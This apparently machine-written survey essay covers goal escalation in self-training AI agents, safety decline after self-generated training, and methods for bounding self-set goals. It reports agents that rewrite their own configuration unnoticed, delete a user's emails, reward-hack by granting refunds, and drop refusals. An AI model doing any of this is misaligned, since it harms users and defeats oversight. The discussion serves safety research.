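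Supplying fresh tasks of suitable difficulty can distinguish an agent that has reached a satiable goal from a system whose task supply has broken down. The agent would have no reason to pursue the new tasks, but the system should start learning again. Prism and vocabulary dropout come close to this test. Both widened the range of questions while leaving the solver's reward essentially unchanged, and the solver reached higher scores, so at least part of R-Zero's plateau was due to a breakdown in task supply.

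A third possible reason for a flat graph is that the model has reached the limit of its capacity, in which case new tasks would not help. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the 3-billion-parameter model appeared to level off on programming tasks after about 200 steps, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving under the same method. The smaller model might have needed more parameters, or its weaker proposer might have run out of useful tasks. Training it on tasks written by one of the larger models would help to show which.

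## Does goal escalation make an agent's aims unbounded?

The homeostatic robot arm stops charging when its battery reaches the set-point. Most of the other systems described so far stop escalating because they run out of suitable tasks or the learner runs out of capacity. This suggests an argument that an agent can have unlimited aims even though each of its goals is modest. None of the papers cited here states the argument in the form given below.

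1. The agent can fully satisfy each goal it sets.
2. The rule that selects goals stops rewarding goals the agent has mastered.
3. There is always a further goal that the agent could learn to reach.
4. Harder goals require more control over the world.
5. The tendency to escalate continues after training, when people are using the agent.

If all five premises are true, putting a limit on each goal does not put a limit on the agent.

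"Unlimited" could mean that the agent never runs out of goals or that its control over its surroundings keeps growing. The first can happen without the second, since a juggling robot could learn a new three-ball pattern every day without ever needing a fourth ball. Premises 2 and 3 support only an endless series of goals. Premise 4 adds growing control, and premise 5 makes that control a concern outside training. The conclusion would be surprising because of premise 1, since a designer might expect an agent with only satiable goals to stop.

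### Goals that end and rules that move on

Premise 1 holds for most of the goals in this literature. The clearest exception is the goal of maximising a mixture of several objectives.

Uncertainty creates a less obvious exception, because it can keep an agent working on a goal that seems satiable. Suppose an arm earns 1 point if the box is on the target, but its blurry camera leaves a 1 percent chance that the box is slightly off. A second look and any needed correction might cut this to 0.1 percent, adding 0.009 points to the expected reward. A third look might add 0.0009. If there is no penalty for looking, the arm always gains by looking again. If each look carries a penalty of 0.001 points, the second is worthwhile and the third is not. Such a goal may therefore need a small penalty for effort, or a rule for when the evidence is good enough, before the agent has nothing more to gain.

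Premise 2 describes most of the selection rules covered earlier, including those based on medium difficulty, learning progress and regret. One exception is the robotic version of Alice, which earns a point for any valid goal.

However, premise 2 concerns the reward for choosing goals. The solver's reward is usually higher for easy tasks, because it completes more of them. When one model plays both roles, its two rewards can be added. Zhao and colleagues write Absolute Zero's objective as the proposer's reward plus the solver's reward times a weight. Suppose the weight is 1 and the solver attempts a task eight times. If it succeeds once, the proposer earns 0.875 and the solver averages about −0.31, because it loses half a point for each wrong answer. The total is 0.56. If it succeeds all eight times, the proposer earns 0 and the solver averages 1, for a total of 1.

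A model that maximised this total would write tasks it could always solve. The same is true for any weight above two thirds. Absolute Zero's proposer still has an incentive to write hard tasks because each response earns only the reward for its own role, so a proposal gets no credit when the solver succeeds. Premise 2 can therefore be true of a selection rule even if the agent as a whole would earn more by staying with easy goals.

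### Where the series of goals stops

The third premise, that a further learnable goal always exists, resembles the formal definition of open-endedness in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Under this definition, a system is open-ended for an observer if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable. Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, some later product will always be harder to predict than the earlier ones. Learnability means that seeing more of the history improves the observer's predictions. A television showing random static isn't novel once the observer has learned its statistics, and one that jumps between unrelated channels isn't learnable because past channels don't help predict the next one.

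Hughes and colleagues also distinguish systems that stay open-ended indefinitely from those that do so only for a limited time. They place AdA, DeepMind's adaptable agent, in the second group. Its environment offered 25 billion task variants, but novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. They expect POET to level off too, once its walkers can cross every terrain its settings allow.

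Self-play on language tasks can stop improving much sooner. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds, and its accuracy peaked in the fourth. A fixed list of goals also limits total learning progress, as shown earlier.

Taken literally, premise 3 is false for a learner of fixed size in a finite world. But these limits come from the agent's abilities and surroundings, and engineers can change both. AdA handled a wider range of environments when its designers gave it a larger network or more tasks. By contrast, a larger battery would not make the homeostatic arm charge past 80 percent.

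The argument can also work with a finite series of goals, which is dangerous if it lasts long enough to include an unacceptable one. Hughes and colleagues suggest using the Internet as a source of tasks for future agents, which a learner is unlikely to exhaust as quickly as a set of mazes. Knowing that such an agent's goals must stop somewhere offers little reassurance unless someone can estimate where.

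### Taller towers and finer placement

The fourth premise, that harder goals require more control over the world, depends on the kind of goal. One robot might add a block to its tower each time it masters the current height. Another might always place the same block on a marked spot, but halve the permitted error each time it succeeds reliably.

| Stage | Blocks in the tower | Permitted error for the single block |
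|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 mm |
| 5 | 5 | 0.6 mm |
| 10 | 10 | 0.02 mm |
| 30 | 30 | less than the width of an atom |

Both robots escalate, because each success makes the next goal harder, and an early copy of either one would fail the later stages. But only the tower builder needs more blocks. By stage 100 it needs 100 of them, or 5,050 if it leaves every tower standing. The precise robot still uses one block, and physical limits stop its progress long before stage 100.

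A robot may still seek more control over its surroundings even when its goal is only to place a block precisely. If the permitted error is 0.02 mm, footsteps in the corridor could shake the block off its mark. The robot could improve its grip, or it could keep people out of the corridor.

The comparison also depends on how one measures control. Empowerment, described earlier, measures in bits how many outcomes an agent can reliably produce. If the precise robot could aim at any spot on a table, halving its error would double the number of distinct positions in each of two directions, adding 2 bits. The tower builder adds only 1 bit when it doubles its maximum height from 10 blocks to 20. By this measure the precise robot gains control faster, so a designer worried about resources should measure materials, energy and space directly.

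Most of the escalation in earlier sections is closer to the precise robot's. Longer mazes and harder programs require more skill or computation, but the engineers decide how many steps and objects the agent gets. Voyager is more like the tower builder because each stage of Minecraft requires new materials.

An agent might also gather resources in anticipation of harder goals. Whether this helps depends on the training. In many of these systems, the environment resets after each episode and the policy earns reward only for the current goal, so the agent gains nothing by hoarding blocks for a later episode. Hoarding could help a robot that keeps its possessions between goals and earns reward for its success across all of them.

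Extreme demands can also arise without escalation. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses a standard thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent's only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible, and it takes over the planet's resources to do so. Its goal never changes, but no number of paper clips is enough. Telling it to make only 100 would seem to solve the problem, assuming it does not keep recounting them. Escalation could bring the problem back if the agent then set itself the goal of making 200, then 300. Premise 4 is plausible for goals like these, where difficulty increases with quantity.

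### What remains after training

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels of incentive, which help make the fifth premise more precise. The ideal objective is what the designer really wants, including safety. The explicit incentives are the pressures the algorithm applies. The agent incentives are what the resulting agent pursues.

Their case study is biological evolution, which they treat as if its ideal objective were beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentives favour only survival and reproduction. Humans nevertheless have desires, such as hunger and sexual desire, that once served survival and reproduction but can now lead to behaviour that does not. For example, people overeat to the point of ill health and use birth control when they have sex.

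Suppose an engineer trains a kitchen robot on goals of medium difficulty. The ideal objective is useful help in the kitchen, and the explicit incentives include rewarding the task generator for raising the difficulty. The strongest form of premise 5 requires a preference for harder goals to become an agent incentive too. The solver's training gives little reason to expect this, because the solver earns reward for reaching whatever goal it receives.

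Engineers usually don't need the task generator after training. In PAIRED, for instance, they want only the protagonist, so they can delete the generator and the antagonist. The protagonist then attempts mazes that people choose, and no generator makes the next maze harder when it succeeds.

Absolute Zero is a partial exception because the same weights propose and solve tasks. The trained model can presumably still write a hard programming task when prompted, but asking it to repair a program does not restart the training cycle. To look for a lasting preference, researchers could tell the model that it had succeeded or failed at a task, then let it freely choose the next one. They could check whether reported success leads it to choose harder tasks, and whether the model before Absolute Zero training does the same.

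Premise 5 is more plausible for agents that keep choosing goals while people use them. Voyager proposes new tasks for as long as it plays. A household robot that practised new skills every night would also need to keep its goal sampler, and each success could change what it tried the next night.

Some software agents keep changing as they are used but have no goal sampler of this kind. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) studies two frameworks, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, in which the language model stays fixed and the agent changes by storing and reusing its experiences. Such an agent may handle harder requests as its memory grows, but if users supply the requests, the agent is not escalating its own goals.

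Agents can also rewrite their own instructions. In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) describe a report that an agent called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job to add new behavioural instructions to its own configuration file. Its behaviour reportedly drifted, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Add-ons for OpenClaw now let it change its configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user.

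The OpenClaw report shows that an agent in use can alter the instructions meant to guide it. It does not show that success led the agent to set harder goals, so it is closer to goal drift than to escalation. In another incident, an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after it compressed its overfull working memory and lost an earlier instruction to ask first. That agent lost a constraint on its task, but the task itself stayed the same.

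### Creativity against control

Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that the usual approach to AI safety fits open-ended search. That approach is to match an agent's incentives to human preferences and to treat any gap between the explicit incentives and the agent's own as a danger. In open-ended search, the explicit incentives are only a guess about what might lead to good results, so it may be desirable for agents to go beyond them. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value, including love, justice and creativity, would disappear if humans devoted themselves entirely to reproduction.

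The case of evolution shows that such a gap can turn out well, but not how often it would. It also provides little evidence about escalation in particular, since a kitchen robot that departs from its training incentives might look for ever harder recipes or might keep making toast.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between creativity and control by comparing two societies trying to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it innovates quickly but may also spread knowledge of new weapons. The other decides what each scientist works on and restricts what they tell one another, which probably slows progress a great deal. It is unclear how to design a system with most of the benefits and little of the risk.

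Ecoffet and colleagues note that attempts to steer natural evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve. The researchers therefore offer few confident recommendations and mostly propose experiments. One is to run an open-ended system for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random seeds to see how far their results diverge.

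Copies of a robot arm that chooses spots on a small table as its goals would probably end up covering much the same spots. The results would be harder to predict for an agent that writes its goals as sentences. How well people can predict an escalating agent may therefore depend more on its goal space than on its rule for choosing goals.

### Open-endedness and its safeguards

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI has to be open-ended. By definition, such an AI can perform a wide range of tasks better than any human, which they think requires it to keep discovering new things. They doubt that training on a fixed set of human data can teach this ability efficiently, because discovery involves adapting to what one has already found. They also think open-ended discovery would help people manage the risks of superhuman AI.

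To limit harm while an agent explores, Hughes and colleagues suggest adapting methods for safe exploration and penalties for large effects on the environment. To keep people informed, they favour interpretability research and systems designed to teach their observers. People should also be able to steer the search, and the system should alert them to important and unexpected results. Governments and other institutions would need to adapt quickly. Hughes and colleagues treat solutions to these problems as minimum requirements, because a system that nobody can understand or direct is of little use.

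Hughes and colleagues' definition seems to link usefulness with safety, since a system is no longer open-ended for people once they cannot learn from it, but the system can keep going after that. They acknowledge that a superhuman AI with a better memory might still find itself open-ended after people had lost track, and conclude that human observers must come first. People can use the definition to tell when they have fallen behind, but someone still has to slow the system down.

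Sheth and colleagues put more weight on timing. They argue that safety research must come before the deployment of open-ended agents, because a safety check covers only what a system has produced so far. Their formal version starts with the expected harm of a product A, given what an observer knows at time t, which they write as R_t(A). The product is acceptable if this is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails if, for some later times t′ and t* with t < t′ < t*,

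R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

Suppose the threshold for expected harm is 0.01, and a safety inspector estimates 0.001 for a three-block tower and 0.2 for a 300-block tower. Approving the robot based only on the estimate for the three-block tower would be a mistake.

This condition defines a kind of failure but does not prove that every open-ended system will fail that way. A program that composed ever stranger but learnable melodies could be open-ended forever without producing anything harmful. Novelty makes a product harder to predict, but not necessarily harmful. Sheth and colleagues similarly note that a parallel condition for alignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

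Open-endedness also differs from escalation. The tower-building robot's next goal is always a tower one block taller than the last, so anyone who has spotted the pattern can predict it. The robot is not open-ended to that observer, even though its demand for blocks keeps growing. A safety programme aimed only at unpredictable systems could miss it.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that no system can maximise safety, speed and novelty together, and that improving any two must worsen the third. They cite reports that OpenClaw gained over 300,000 users within 60 days and that its add-on registry grew to more than 5,400 entries, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This example shows security lagging behind rapid growth, but it cannot show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

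Sheth and colleagues answer three opposing views. Some researchers expect groups of open-ended agents to develop cooperation without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not last over long periods or under weaker constraints, and that groups can also amplify failures. Others point out that open-ended methods can find weaknesses in AI models and make them more robust. The reply accepts this benefit but adds that the same methods can also produce failures that are harder to predict. A third objection is that safety measures may be ineffective or slow down valuable research. Sheth and colleagues respond that they want early safety analysis and do not favour broad limits on development.

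That reply narrows their disagreement with Hughes and colleagues, who want safety and open-endedness research to proceed together because the right safeguards may depend on the system's design. Both groups could accept continued work in closed test environments, but they would be more likely to disagree about releasing a system whose safeguards were unfinished.

### Risk that comes with general intelligence

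Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that a generally intelligent agent needs autonomy, creativity, lifelong learning and the motivation to pursue goals it has generated itself. He thinks even a robot waiter would need all of these, because nobody can specify every situation in advance. The same abilities would let it deceive, disobey and cause harm, and continued learning might erase its "factory settings" for good behaviour. If he is right, removing goal escalation would leave much of the risk in place.

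Minai therefore considers perfect alignment impossible and proposes "bounded alignment" as a realistic aim. An agent meets this standard if its behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects. Minai models the term on bounded rationality, and the standard resembles Simon's satisficing. But it applies to how acceptable people find the agent's behaviour and does not limit the goals the agent may adopt.

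Minai's argument works better for general intelligence than for escalation. A robot waiter has to invent goals such as finding a clean glass, but it needs them only until it has filled the customer's order. It does not need to look for increasingly difficult work. Minai also includes hunger and thirst among the drives that motivate intelligent animals, and those can be satisfied. His paper reports no experiments and relies mostly on comparisons with people and animals. It best supports the escalation argument on premise 5, because a robot that must keep learning throughout its life may also have to keep choosing what to practise.

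### Safety before and after self-generated training

Zhao and colleagues report that the version of Absolute Zero based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters occasionally produced troubling passages of reasoning. They show one well-known example, which they call an "uh-oh moment". One example doesn't show how common such reasoning was, whether the starting model would have produced it too, or whether harder tasks contributed to it.

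Later studies tested models before and after training. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small instruction-following models for 500 steps with each of two methods, Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL, both of which train a model on problems it generates. The models refused 96 to 99 percent of 520 harmful requests before training and about 70 to 75 percent after it. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps, after which the rates levelled off.

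Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found declines on several safety tests in every Absolute Zero model they examined. They also trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, testing them every ten, and safety tended to fall as training went on. These models started from base or coding versions of Qwen. Liu and colleagues started from models that already refused nearly all harmful requests, so their later study is better evidence that self-generated training can undo existing safety training.

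Of the systems in these tests, SEAgent is the most clearly designed to escalate, as it writes harder computer tasks as it improves. Shao and colleagues found that its safety declined in most of the risk categories they tested. Before training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but afterwards it carried out such instructions and clicked on the sites.

Similar losses occurred without escalation. A separate coding agent with a similar name, SE-Agent, worked through a fixed set of software problems for three rounds and stored strategies from them, with no change to its language model. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code. With the stored strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4 percent of requests, down from 99.4 percent. The rate of successful attacks rose less, from 0.6 to 20.6 percent, because many of the requests it no longer refused still did not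 produce working harmful code.

In another experiment, a program called AFlow searched for the best way to organise several calls to a fixed language model on ordinary coding problems. The winning arrangement generated three answers and selected one. When the request was harmful, the selection step could favour the most complete version of the attack.

| System | What changed | Did success lead to harder tasks? | Effect on safety |
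|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, in Liu and colleagues' tests | Model weights | Probably | Refusals fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% |
| SEAgent | Model weights | Yes, by design | Safety declined in most risk categories |
| SE-Agent | Stored strategies | No | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| AFlow | Organisation of model calls | No | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

Absolute Zero is marked "probably" because Chae and colleagues found that its tasks got harder in a different model, and the safety study did not report task difficulty. The tests differ too much to compare the sizes of the declines. But the last two rows show that safety can fall sharply even when an agent's tasks do not escalate.

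Success can also change a deployed agent without making its goals harder. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its ratings. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then learned to associate refunds with good ratings, which caused its safety to collapse by round 60. The agent had found an easier way to score well, which is closer to reward hacking than to escalation.

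Shao and colleagues point out that self-trained models became less safe even when the data they generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. But comparing a model before and after training cannot show whether rising difficulty contributed to the decline. A cleaner test would be to run Absolute Zero twice for the same number of steps, once as designed and once with the difficulty held at its starting level.

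Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training may be shallow and easy to erode, and that repeated practice may teach an agent to put its goal ahead of its constraints. The first explanation applies to almost any further training. The second could apply to an agent whose goals escalate, but also to one that pursues the same goal many times.

Most of these tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. A model that complies more often is easier to misuse, but complying is nearly the opposite of setting its own ever larger aims. Evidence for premise 4 would have to show an agent using more materials, energy or access as its goals got harder. Shao and colleagues list unnecessary resource consumption among the possible outcomes they did not test.

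## Ways to limit self-set goals

An engineer can limit self-set goals by restricting which goals an agent may choose, where its curriculum ends, how long it runs, or how much reward it can collect. Each of these limits leaves other quantities unrestricted. For example, a limit on the number of practice rounds does not limit how many blocks a robot uses in each round.

### Restricting the choice of goals

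The simplest limit is a closed goal space, like the 30 cm square that contains all the robot arm's targets. A language model can also propose tasks within a closed space. *cMALC-D* (Satheesh, Powell and Wei, 2025) uses one to choose traffic conditions for training a group of traffic-light controllers. The model receives the results of recent training and proposes the next conditions, but it can only set values for a fixed list of variables. If its proposals become too similar, the method mixes the latest one with an earlier one. The mixture lies between the two, so it adds variety without widening the range. On three traffic networks, the controllers performed better under new conditions than controllers trained with earlier curriculum methods.

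A closed goal space limits the agent's goals but not what it does to reach them. A robot arm that pushes a box to a permitted spot can still knock a cup off the table. Goal spaces made of sentences are also hard to check in advance because sentences can be combined in many ways.

Engineers can instead screen each goal when the agent proposes it. Absolute Zero's execution checks do this, but only for validity. Screening for safety is harder because it requires judging what the agent might do in pursuit of the goal. If one proposal in 100 is unacceptable and the screen catches 99 percent of those, about one unacceptable goal will still get through in every 10,000 proposals. That number could grow as the goals get harder, especially if the engineers tested the screen only on easy ones.

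A screen that allows each goal to need up to 10 percent more material than the last one sets no overall limit. After 50 such steps, the agent could be using 117 times as much material as at the start. A screen with a fixed maximum would cap this growth.

*OMNI* (Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a different kind of filter, a language model that judges which tasks are interesting. An agent that chooses tasks by learning progress alone can keep practising trivial variations, such as collecting eleven pieces of wood after it has learned to collect ten. In OMNI, the language model is given a list of the tasks the agent already does well and picks out the interesting ones from the rest. The agent then mostly practises interesting tasks on which it is improving. In Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, this worked better than choosing tasks at random or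 by learning progress alone. In a 2024 successor, OMNI-EPIC, language models also write new environments as code, and a filter rejects those that add little to the earlier ones.

OMNI's filter limits repetition but does not limit difficulty. It may even make difficulty rise faster, because it removes many of the small steps between stages. An engineer could use the same model to judge whether goals are acceptable rather than interesting, but a model that is good at one of these judgements may be poor at the other.

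### Goals that serve a purpose

A screen only removes goals, but *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework in which people also direct what the robot practises. A purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot, such as fruit sorted into containers. The robot must represent this purpose internally, either as a need, which the designer builds in, or as a mission, which the robot learns. In a particular kitchen, the mission becomes a concrete goal, such as bananas in the basket and pears in the bowl.

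The framework divides the problem of combining autonomy with alignment into four parts:

- The robot's purposes have to match the human ones.
- The robot has to weigh purposes that compete with one another.
- It has to turn each purpose into goals for the place it is in.
- It has to learn to achieve those goals.

Baldassarre and colleagues define a robot's goal as aligned with a person's when both goals correspond to the same set of states in the world. Suppose a user wants ripe pears in the bowl, but the robot's camera cannot distinguish ripe pears from unripe ones. Both may describe the goal as "pears in the bowl", but a bowl of unripe pears would satisfy only the robot's goal.

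The framework gives two conditions for success. Let P be the set of states that fulfil the user's purpose, C(s) the robot's competence at reaching state s, and θ a threshold. In simplified notation, the first condition is

C(s) > θ for at least one state s in P,

and the second is

C(s) > θ for every state s in P.

The first condition applies if any result that fulfils the purpose will do. The second applies if the user wants the robot to prepare for later requests. For example, four pieces of fruit can go into three containers in 81 ways. The robot needs to be reliable at only one of them under the first condition, but at all 81 under the second.

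Both conditions can be met in full, so they could serve as stopping points. However, for the second case, Baldassarre and colleagues suggest maximising average competence over P. This objective has no threshold, so it still favours improving from 96 to 97 percent when the user would have accepted 95.

To illustrate how purposes compete, they describe a hypothetical robot that should visit a person during the day and also keep its battery charged. The robot multiplies the value of each purpose by a priority. With priorities of 10 for visiting and 2 for charging, it goes to the charger only if charging is more than five times as valuable as a visit. It therefore risks running out of power, and at night it passes close to the sleeping person. The user then lowers the priority of visiting to 5 and gives night visits a negative value, after which the robot charges when necessary and leaves the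 person alone at night. The example shows how a user could correct the robot, but it is not evidence that a real robot would respond this way.

*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) tests part of the idea on a simulated robot arm with a red, a green and a blue cube. A user says, for example, "learn to manipulate blue objects", and a language model picks out the relevant objects. The arm then starts each attempt near one of them. The reward gives equal weight to new experiences, being within 15 cm of the object, and lifting it at least 5 cm.

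The researchers compared this arm with two others that explored without a purpose. The arm with a purpose did better on goals that involved the relevant cube. It learned to pick that cube up and put it in a box, which the others had not begun to learn. It did somewhat worse with the irrelevant cube. Each purpose had only three training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The purpose narrowed the range of goals but did not specify how much skill with blue objects was enough. The arm could also collect the rewards for closeness and lifting at every step, so only the length of training capped them. The wider framework allows goals to expand in another way, because robots can create new missions to support existing ones. A robot with a mission to sort fruit might give itself another to obtain more containers.

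### A curriculum with a destination

Self-paced reinforcement learning sets an end point for the whole curriculum. The designer specifies the tasks that the agent should eventually handle, and the agent works towards them from easier ones. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning*, represent the current mix of practice tasks as a probability distribution p and the designer's target mix as another distribution μ. Training maximises

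J(p, π) − α · KL(p ‖ μ).

Here J(p, π) is the average total reward that policy π earns on tasks drawn from p. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much p differs from μ and is zero when they are identical. The weight α sets how much this difference counts.

The reward term favours tasks the agent already does well, which is the opposite of the rules that retire mastered goals. The tasks get harder only because the penalty moves them towards the target μ. Once p matches μ, the penalty is zero and no longer makes the tasks harder.

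Suppose a robot arm pushes a box to spots at an average distance of m cm, and the designer wants an average of 20 cm. If both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the divergence is (20 − m)²/8. A beginner's average reward might be 1 − m/40, and the objective is then highest when

m = 20 − 0.1/α.

After practice, the reward might fall only half as fast with distance, as 1 − m/80. The best distance is then 20 − 0.05/α.

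| Weight α | Average distance for the beginner | Average distance after practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 cm | 15 cm |
| 0.02 | 15 cm | 17.5 cm |
| 0.1 | 19 cm | 19.5 cm |

More skill and a larger weight both move the targets outwards, but neither moves the average past 20 cm, as long as farther spots don't earn more reward.

Klink and colleagues keep α at zero for the first few rounds, then choose it so that the penalty equals a fixed share of the agent's recent average reward. For an arm that earns no reward, α is therefore zero, and the penalty doesn't affect its targets until it begins to succeed. The method does produce escalation, partly caused by the agent's success, but toward a definite end point.

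The method also limits how far p can move in one update. In the example, if the spread stayed the same, a maximum divergence of 0.5 between successive distributions would let the average distance change by at most 2 cm. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that the agent's estimates of its own reward can be wrong, and that this limit keeps the curriculum from relying on them too heavily.

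Klink and colleagues report that their method matched or outperformed existing curriculum methods in several simulated environments. An earlier version, in *Self-Paced Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2019), greatly reduced the practice needed on three robotics tasks, including catching a ball in a cup. *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses a target distribution in the same way.

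This approach mainly requires someone to know the target. That suits an arm with one job, but not a robot meant to discover useful skills that nobody has listed. The target also limits only which tasks the arm practices. After the arm reaches it, training continues to raise its reward on those tasks by whatever means earn the most. If the designer moves the target to 30 cm once the arm masters 20 cm, the escalation continues, with a person as part of the loop.

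### Deciding when to stop

Wang and colleagues, who ran R-Zero for 15 rounds, designed a rule to stop training around the point where accuracy peaks. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers. They then compare how well it predicts the next round with how well it predicts the round it learned from. The gain in round t is

C(t) = average error on round t − average error on round t − 1.

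Training stops when the gain, meaning the drop in error, stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. If the error first falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the gain is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.03. Later gains of 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01 would end training because the last two are below the threshold.

In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six rounds before it began to decline. Four other signals, including the variety of the model's wording and the spread of its rewards, gave no clear warning.

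The measure has two weaknesses. First, the gain can be zero even when the questions have changed. When the small model fits the earlier round exactly, the gain equals the divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy, or variety. Suppose half of one round's questions are about algebra and half about geometry, and in the next round 90 percent are about algebra. If only the topic counts, the divergence is 0.53 bits, but entropy falls by the same amount, so the gain is zero. Second, the gain is high for random text because the small model cannot predict it, so training continues even though there is nothing to learn. Epiplexity, the measure that Liu and colleagues used, does not have this second weakness.

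Even a perfect version of the rule would stop an agent only when it ran out of new material, so an agent that kept finding harder tasks to learn from would never trigger it. The rule protects performance and saves computation, but it does little to limit successful escalation.

A fixed budget ends training whether or not the agent is still learning. The language model that designed StarCraft battles, for instance, was limited to 16 tasks for its curriculum. A budget can also limit the resources that make escalation worrying. A tower-building robot with ten blocks cannot build a tower of eleven, however its goals change.

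A budget has to cover the agent's whole life to limit its total use of resources. If a robot building towers gets 100 new blocks for every goal and leaves its towers standing, it will have used 100,000 blocks after a thousand goals. The limit must also be outside the agent's control, since some software agents can already edit their own configuration. Even then, a budget only limits how much the agent uses, so the robot could still break a window with a single block.

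### Bounded rewards and aspirations

A homeostatic reward removes the incentive to go beyond a set-point. Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö argue that bounded objectives of this kind are safer because they reduce the incentive for extreme actions. Their paper *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2025) presents small grid worlds that test whether agents respect such limits. In a homeostatic test, the agent has to eat enough but loses points if it eats too much, so an agent that maximises food will score badly. The benchmarks can detect this mistake, but they do not include a method for training an agent to avoid it.

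Researchers have also combined homeostasis with curiosity, though the word "homeostatic" does not guarantee a limit. Magrans de Abril and Kanai (2018), in *Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning with homeostatic regulation*, use the reward

e₁ − α · e₂,

where e₁ is the agent's error in predicting the next state. The second error, e₂, comes from a model that also knows what the agent will do after that. The first term draws the agent towards surprises and the second towards familiar situations. But the second term has no set-point, and the agent never has enough familiarity. If the errors are 5 and 2 and α is 1, the reward is 3 before rescaling, however many times the agent has earned it already.

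In a simulated space with three rooms, a larger α gave the agent a more accurate model of its surroundings. An agent that moved at random had an even lower error, 0.67 compared with 0.87 for the best curious agent. Magrans de Abril and Kanai consider this comparison unfair because every episode began at a random place, so the random agent saw everything. When all episodes began in the bottom room, the random agent reached the top room far less often than any of the curious agents. These results show how well the agents explored, but not that an agent ever stops seeking more exploration.

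Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have designed agents that aim for a specified result instead of the highest one. Suppose the aspiration is to make 100 paper clips, and the agent can use a machine that makes 50 or one that makes 250. A maximiser would use the larger machine. An aspiration-based agent can use it with a probability of one quarter, because

0.25 × 250 + 0.75 × 50 = 100.

In a task with several steps, the agent adjusts its aspiration after each step so that the expected total stays on target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends this to several quantities at once, such as the number of clips and the amount of electricity used. Usually many policies satisfy the aspiration, so the designer can choose among them by other criteria, such as how much they disturb the surroundings.

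Outcomes can be extreme even when their average is moderate. A one-in-ten chance of making 1,000 clips, and otherwise none, has an expected value of 100 clips, so the designer may need to limit the spread as well. A fixed aspiration limits only the current goal. If every success raises the next aspiration, as with Simon's house dealer, the goals may still escalate even though each one is modest.

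### Satisfied without solving the task

Bounded rewards can also fail if the agent can satisfy them directly. Metoyer (2026) tested this in MiniGrid in *Satisfied, Not Solving*. In the main task, the agent had up to 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. It earned between 0.1 and almost 1 point for reaching the goal, with more points for getting there faster.

The agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up, and to open or close doors. Each need started every episode at 0.5, grew a little at each step, and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it began at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. When the drive fell, the agent received a reward equal to the drop.

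In some experiments, Metoyer added an action that reset all three needs to zero. The table shows in how many of 20 training runs the agent learned to solve the task in at least 90 percent of episodes. Normalisation, a common step, rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

| Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
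| 1/160 | On | 20 | 1 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| 1/40 | On | 11 | 1 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| All runs | | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

In a second task, where the agent had to unlock a door and pick up a ball, the result was 20 of 20 without the reset and 0 of 20 with it.

The agents would have received more reward by solving the task. The rewards for satisfying needs cancel as they did for the homeostatic arm, so their sum cannot exceed the starting drive of 0.75, with or without discounting.

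The agent cannot exceed the cap by resetting the needs. The first reset can earn 0.75 points. If the three needs then grow to 0.1 each, the drive rises to 0.03 and the agent loses 0.03 points, which another reset only earns back.

An agent that never reaches the goal earns at most 0.75 per episode. Metoyer calculated what an agent could earn by solving the task on 200 layouts. In the settings with a reset action, this was at least 1.46 on every layout. The best solutions found used the reset once or twice and then went to the goal. The trained agents earned only about 0.7.

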